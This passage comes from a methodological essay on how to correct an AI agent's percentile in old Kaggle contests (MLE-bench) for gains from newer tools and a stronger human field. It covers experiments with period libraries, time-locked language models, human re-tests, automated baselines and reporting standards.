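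1. Take the contest's closing date as the cutoff, and reapply its rules on outside data and models.
2. Install the libraries and pretrained weights that were public by that date, and block internet access.
3. Run the agent several times with these tools and several times with today's, keeping the language model and the working time the same.
4. Score all the predictions on the same test data.
5. Find both average scores on the old leaderboard, convert the two percentiles to the score scale, and subtract.

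In the 2016 BNP Paribas contest, for example, the agent could use XGBoost but not CatBoost. If it beat 80% of the field with today's tools and 63% with the old ones, its scores would be 0.84 and 0.34, so t₁ would be 0.5.

The computing cost is moderate. Chan and colleagues recommend at least three attempts per contest, each with 24 hours on a machine with one A10 graphics processor. Running the 22 low-complexity MLE-bench contests with both toolsets would take 3,168 machine-hours, and running all 75 would take 10,800. At an assumed $3 an hour, the 22 contests would cost about $9,500 and all 75 about $32,400, plus language model fees.

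Here too, adding contests would help more than adding attempts. In the five older contests described earlier, the gains from CatBoost had a standard deviation of about 1. With that much variation, 22 contests would give the average gain a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.45, and 75 would narrow it to about ±0.25.

A deep-learning library from 2016 may not work with a graphics processor from 2021, and the agent may write code for a newer version of a library than the one installed. These problems would lower the agent's score with the old tools and exaggerate t₁, although a contestant at the time wouldn't have faced them. The evaluator should therefore give the agent the old documentation and count failed attempts separately.

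### Later knowledge in the language model

A solver from 2001 contains no methods from 2019, so running it restores the older method. Installing old libraries for an agent restores much less, because its language model was trained on later techniques. An agent without CatBoost can write its own code to convert categories the way CatBoost does. The run then measures only what the packaged software adds, which is usually less than the full gain from newer tools.

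The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after the cutoff date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions on three models. They worked for about 82.5% of direct questions about facts and 70% of questions about the meanings of words, but only 19.2% of cases where the later knowledge affected the answer indirectly. For instance, a model told to use a 2018 cutoff should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them came after the cutoff.

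Contest work resembles the Olympics question more than the factual ones, because nobody asks the agent what CatBoost is. The agent's knowledge of later developments affects which columns it builds, which models it tries first and when it stops, and it can make these choices without mentioning anything recent.

Forecasting is another test, because a model that has forgotten an outcome should predict it no more accurately than one that hasn't happened yet. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some of which were resolved before the models' training data ended. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of their advantage on those questions. Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the problem, since over 98% of it contained no explicit reference to later events.

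Many agents now use reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the evidence on these models conflicts. In the forecasting experiment, they kept more of their advantage than other models did. But on the indirect questions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, the instructions worked about 70% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and half the time for OpenAI's o3, far more often than for ordinary models.

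Better prompts help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate the cutoff and recall what was relevant and known at that date. Combining the two steps worked best, especially on indirect questions, but success still varied with how far back the cutoff was. None of these experiments involved writing code for a contest, so an evaluator can't use them to estimate how much of t₁ a prompt would recover.

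A more thorough remedy is to use a language model trained only on text from before the contest. Several exist, most of them built for research in finance or history. Yan, Tang and colleagues trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 (*DatedGPT*, 2026). Kelly, Malamud and colleagues produced a version for each month of the same period (*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, 2026). *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists others with much earlier cutoffs, including GPT-1900.

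These models are far too weak to act as agents. Yan and colleagues' models have 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Kelly and colleagues' largest have 4 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the 2024 version of DatedGPT scored 23.7%, no better than guessing. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. When they showed such models examples of Python code, the only correct programs the models wrote were single lines or small changes to an example, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

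Training a capable model for each cutoff would take an enormous amount of computing time. Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours on an A100 processor for 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Training time rises roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take about 11 million hours. There may not be enough good text from before 2016 to fill such a training set. Facts from after the cutoff can also slip through the filters, as information about the United Nations did with talkie.

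Even a capable time-locked model would need to be compared with a similar model. If an agent built on a model time-locked to 2016 did worse than one built on the best model of 2026, the gap would reflect better training methods as well as later knowledge. Levine and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing talkie with a "modern twin" of the same design trained on recent web pages. An evaluator could do the same with versions time-locked to 2016 and 2024. Until time-locked models improve, an agent built on one could at best give a lower bound on what is possible with the knowledge of the period. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats its time-locked forecasts as a conservative lower bound.

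For now, the most practical check is probably to read the agent's programs. A reviewer can list the techniques in them that first appeared after the contest, and the evaluator can rerun the programs without those techniques. This won't catch an older technique that the agent chose because of something learned after the contest.

### People with today's tools

Estimating t₂ requires human participants. An experimenter could recruit skilled competitors who never entered the old contest, randomly assign half of them tools from the contest's era and the other half today's tools, and give both groups the same time limit. On the old field's scale, the first group would average g and the second g + t₂.

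The estimate of g depends on whether the recruits resemble today's entrants and work as hard as people in a real contest. The estimate of t₂ is more trustworthy, because low motivation would lower both groups' scores. Today's tools include AI agents, so the experimenter has to decide whether to allow them. If agents are allowed, some people may submit little more than an agent's work, and t₂ will include the agents' contribution.

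A 2003 contest at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, is a partial precedent. Entrants had to find the useful columns in data with many useless ones. Guyon et al. (2004), in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, count 1,863 entries during development and 135 complete final entries. Undergraduates later worked on the same data for a course, where they were given a ready-made toolkit and asked to beat a set of baselines. *Competitive baseline methods set new standards* (2007) reports that the students matched or exceeded the contest's best entries.

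The students probably had less experience than the winners, so the toolkit and the teaching seem to have made up for a lot of missing skill. But no group worked without the toolkit, and the contest's results were already public, including the columns that entrants had selected. Another course page, *NIPS 2003 feature selection challenges* (2007), has students read the report on the contest and then repeat its best entries. That is a sensible exercise, but as an experiment it would mostly measure how well people can copy a known solution.

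Published solutions are the main difficulty with any human re-test. People entering a new contest today have modern tools but can't read its winner's write-up, so a re-test with recruits who already know the winning idea will make today's field look too strong. The effect on t₂ is harder to predict, because a solution written for old libraries may help the group using old tools more than the group using modern ones. To limit these problems, the experimenter can choose a contest with few write-ups, rename its columns, rewrite its description, and exclude anyone who recognizes it.

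Re-running one contest takes a manageable number of people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, estimating t₂ to within ±0.5 takes about 31 people per group. At an assumed 40 hours each and $75 an hour, 62 people would cost $186,000, many times more than the agent runs. Having each person do two contests, one with each toolset, would be cheaper, provided that the pairing of contests and toolsets varies between people. If each person's two results correlate at 0.5, 16 people would be enough and would cost $96,000. With either design, the result could be specific to the chosen contests, so spreading the people over several contests would be better.

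Many recruits may also never finish. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day data-science contest in October 2025 that allowed any AI tools. It drew more than 400 registrations, but only 80 people, in 29 teams, submitted successfully. At that rate, an experimenter who needs 62 finishers would have to recruit about 300 people, though paying them should reduce the dropout. The organizers also placed AI systems working alone in the ranking. With 29 teams, each place spans 3.4 percentile points, which is enough to distinguish a weak system from a strong one but too coarse to separate two similar ones.

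### The margin over automated software

An easier experiment is to keep the agent's tools unchanged and measure its margin over a tool-only baseline, an automated program run without the agent. The evaluator should choose the program and its settings before seeing any leaderboard result, and run it on the same training data as the agent. If the agent beats 80% of the field and the program beats 60%, their standard normal scores are 0.84 and 0.25, so the agent's margin is 0.59.

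Even at ten hours per run and three runs per contest, 22 contests would take only 660 machine-hours, or about $2,000 at the same assumed price. Tables, images and text need different baselines, but one person could set them up. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* includes a similar comparison of Agent K with pretrained models for tables, on contests from 2011 to 2025.

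The margin estimates how much the agent adds to software that anyone could run. A stronger or weaker field moves the agent and the software by the same amount on the score scale, so the margin depends less on the contest's year than a percentile does. It doesn't show where the agent would rank among people today, and it gives t₁ only if the evaluator also runs an older program.

*DSBench* (2024), a benchmark that includes Kaggle contests, measures a similar margin without using ranks. Its Relative Performance Gap is

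(1/N) × Σᵢ max( (pᵢ − bᵢ) / (gᵢ − bᵢ), 0 )

where N is the number of contests, pᵢ is the agent's score in contest i, bᵢ is a baseline's score and gᵢ is a human expert's score (unrelated to the field gain g). Suppose that automated software serves as the baseline and scores 0.80, the expert scores 0.85 and the agent 0.83. The agent has then covered 60% of the distance between them.

This formula can fail in old contests. If modern software beats the expert, the denominator is negative, so an agent that beats the software gets zero while an agent that does worse gets a positive score. Replacing negative results with zero also hides contests in which the agent did worse than the software. Reporting separate scores for the agent, the software and the expert avoids both problems.

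The basic flaw of the margin, as with AutoGluon earlier, is that it credits the agent with any gain from published discoveries or specialized models that the baseline lacks. A weak baseline makes this worse, so the evaluator should use the strongest program available and state its version.

### Contests that have closed for good

All of these experiments need the contest's data, and an official score also requires Kaggle to accept late submissions. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), who train research agents on Kaggle contests, report that two MLE-bench contests have permanently closed and that their official downloads and submission pages are gone. These are a 2012 contest on insults in online comments and a 2013 contest on detecting right whale calls in sound recordings.

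Neither contest now accepts late submissions. New users also can't rebuild the MLE-bench versions in the normal way, because the benchmark's preparation program downloads the original data from Kaggle. Researchers who kept copies of the data can still use them. Yang and colleagues had stored the data for all their contests in advance, and their training set includes the contest on insults.

Both closed contests are in the low-complexity set and are among the oldest in the benchmark, where comparing toolsets would be most informative. Chan and colleagues say that a third old contest in that set, on predicting which requests for free pizza succeed, should be dropped because one column gives away the answer. That leaves 11 of the 14 low-complexity contests that closed by 2018 for a new study.

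If a contest no longer accepts late submissions, this affects a comparison of toolsets less than it affects a single placement. Both runs can use the same rebuilt test set, so any quirks in that set affect both scores. Researchers can still use the leaderboards that MLE-bench saved in 2024 to convert the difference between the scores to standard deviations. The comparison would be impossible if the contest data were lost.

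Old software disappears too. Fichte and colleagues write that searching for data and programs from 20 years ago "feels like digging through a burnt library". The source code of siege seems to be lost, and they couldn't get another early solver, BerkMin, to run on a recent version of Linux. For long-term experiments, they advise against relying on containers such as Docker, which package a program with the software it needs. MLE-bench's standard set-up uses Docker, so its maintainers would do well to archive the individual packages too.

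### Combining the corrections

The hypothetical agent from earlier beats 80% of an old field, which gives it a score of 0.84. In this example, the field gain is 0.38 and the tool gain is 0.5 for both agents and people.

| Comparison | Calculation | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Old field, agent with today's tools | 0.84 | 80 |
| Old field, agent with the tools of the time | 0.84 − 0.5 = 0.34 | 63 |
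| Today's field, everyone with today's tools | 0.84 − 0.5 − 0.38 = −0.04 | 48 |

An agent that seemed to beat four-fifths of people is therefore slightly below today's median. Correcting for today's field requires knowing people's gain from tools, t₂, so an analyst who has measured only t₁ has to assume that agents and people benefit equally.

The result also depends heavily on the two estimates. The next table shows the agent's percentile in today's field for a range of plausible values.

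| Tool gain | Field gain 0.18 | Field gain 0.38 | Field gain 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68 | 60 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 48 | 41 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 37 | 30 |

The full range of 30 to 68 assumes both estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the ranges for the tool gain and the field gain are 95% confidence intervals with independent errors, the combined interval is about 35 to 63. The agent could still be on either side of the median, but its original 80 is well outside the interval.

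The corrected percentile varies less for an agent near the top. An agent that beat 99% of the old field would beat between 83% and 97% of today's field across the values in the same table, and 93% with the middle values.

The errors may not be independent, though, because a field gain estimated from returning entrants may already include some of the tool gain. Subtracting both gains would then count that part twice. In the example, if 0.2 of the 0.38 came from tools, the correct percentile would be 56 instead of 48. Entering the same agent in comparable old and current contests avoids the double counting, because the agent's drop between them measures g + t₂ directly.

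An average tool gain can also be badly wrong for a single contest. CatBoost's gains over XGBoost in the five older contests ranged from −0.4 to 2.0. With a field gain of 0.38, the lowest of these would put the agent at the 81st percentile and the highest would put it at the 6th. An analyst should therefore measure the tool gain in the contest itself, or report only a corrected average over many contests.

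### What to report

Most of the information that readers need for such a correction is cheap to publish. The list of software in Yang and colleagues is a good model. It names the main libraries in the agents' environment with exact versions, such as XGBoost 3.2.0 and CatBoost 1.2.10, and installing them reproduces all 122 packages. For each old contest, a report on an agent's placement should state:

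- the contest's name and closing date, and whether the test data is Kaggle's own or rebuilt, with the version of the benchmark
- the agent's toolset, including library versions, pretrained weights, hardware, working time, internet access, and the language model with its knowledge cutoff
- the score and rank of a tool-only baseline, with the program's version, settings and running time
- the number of teams in the field, and how many tied with the agent
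- the agent's raw score and percentile in each attempt, including attempts that produced no valid entry
- the corrected percentile for period tools and for today's field, with the tool gain and field gain behind each and the range that results from varying them
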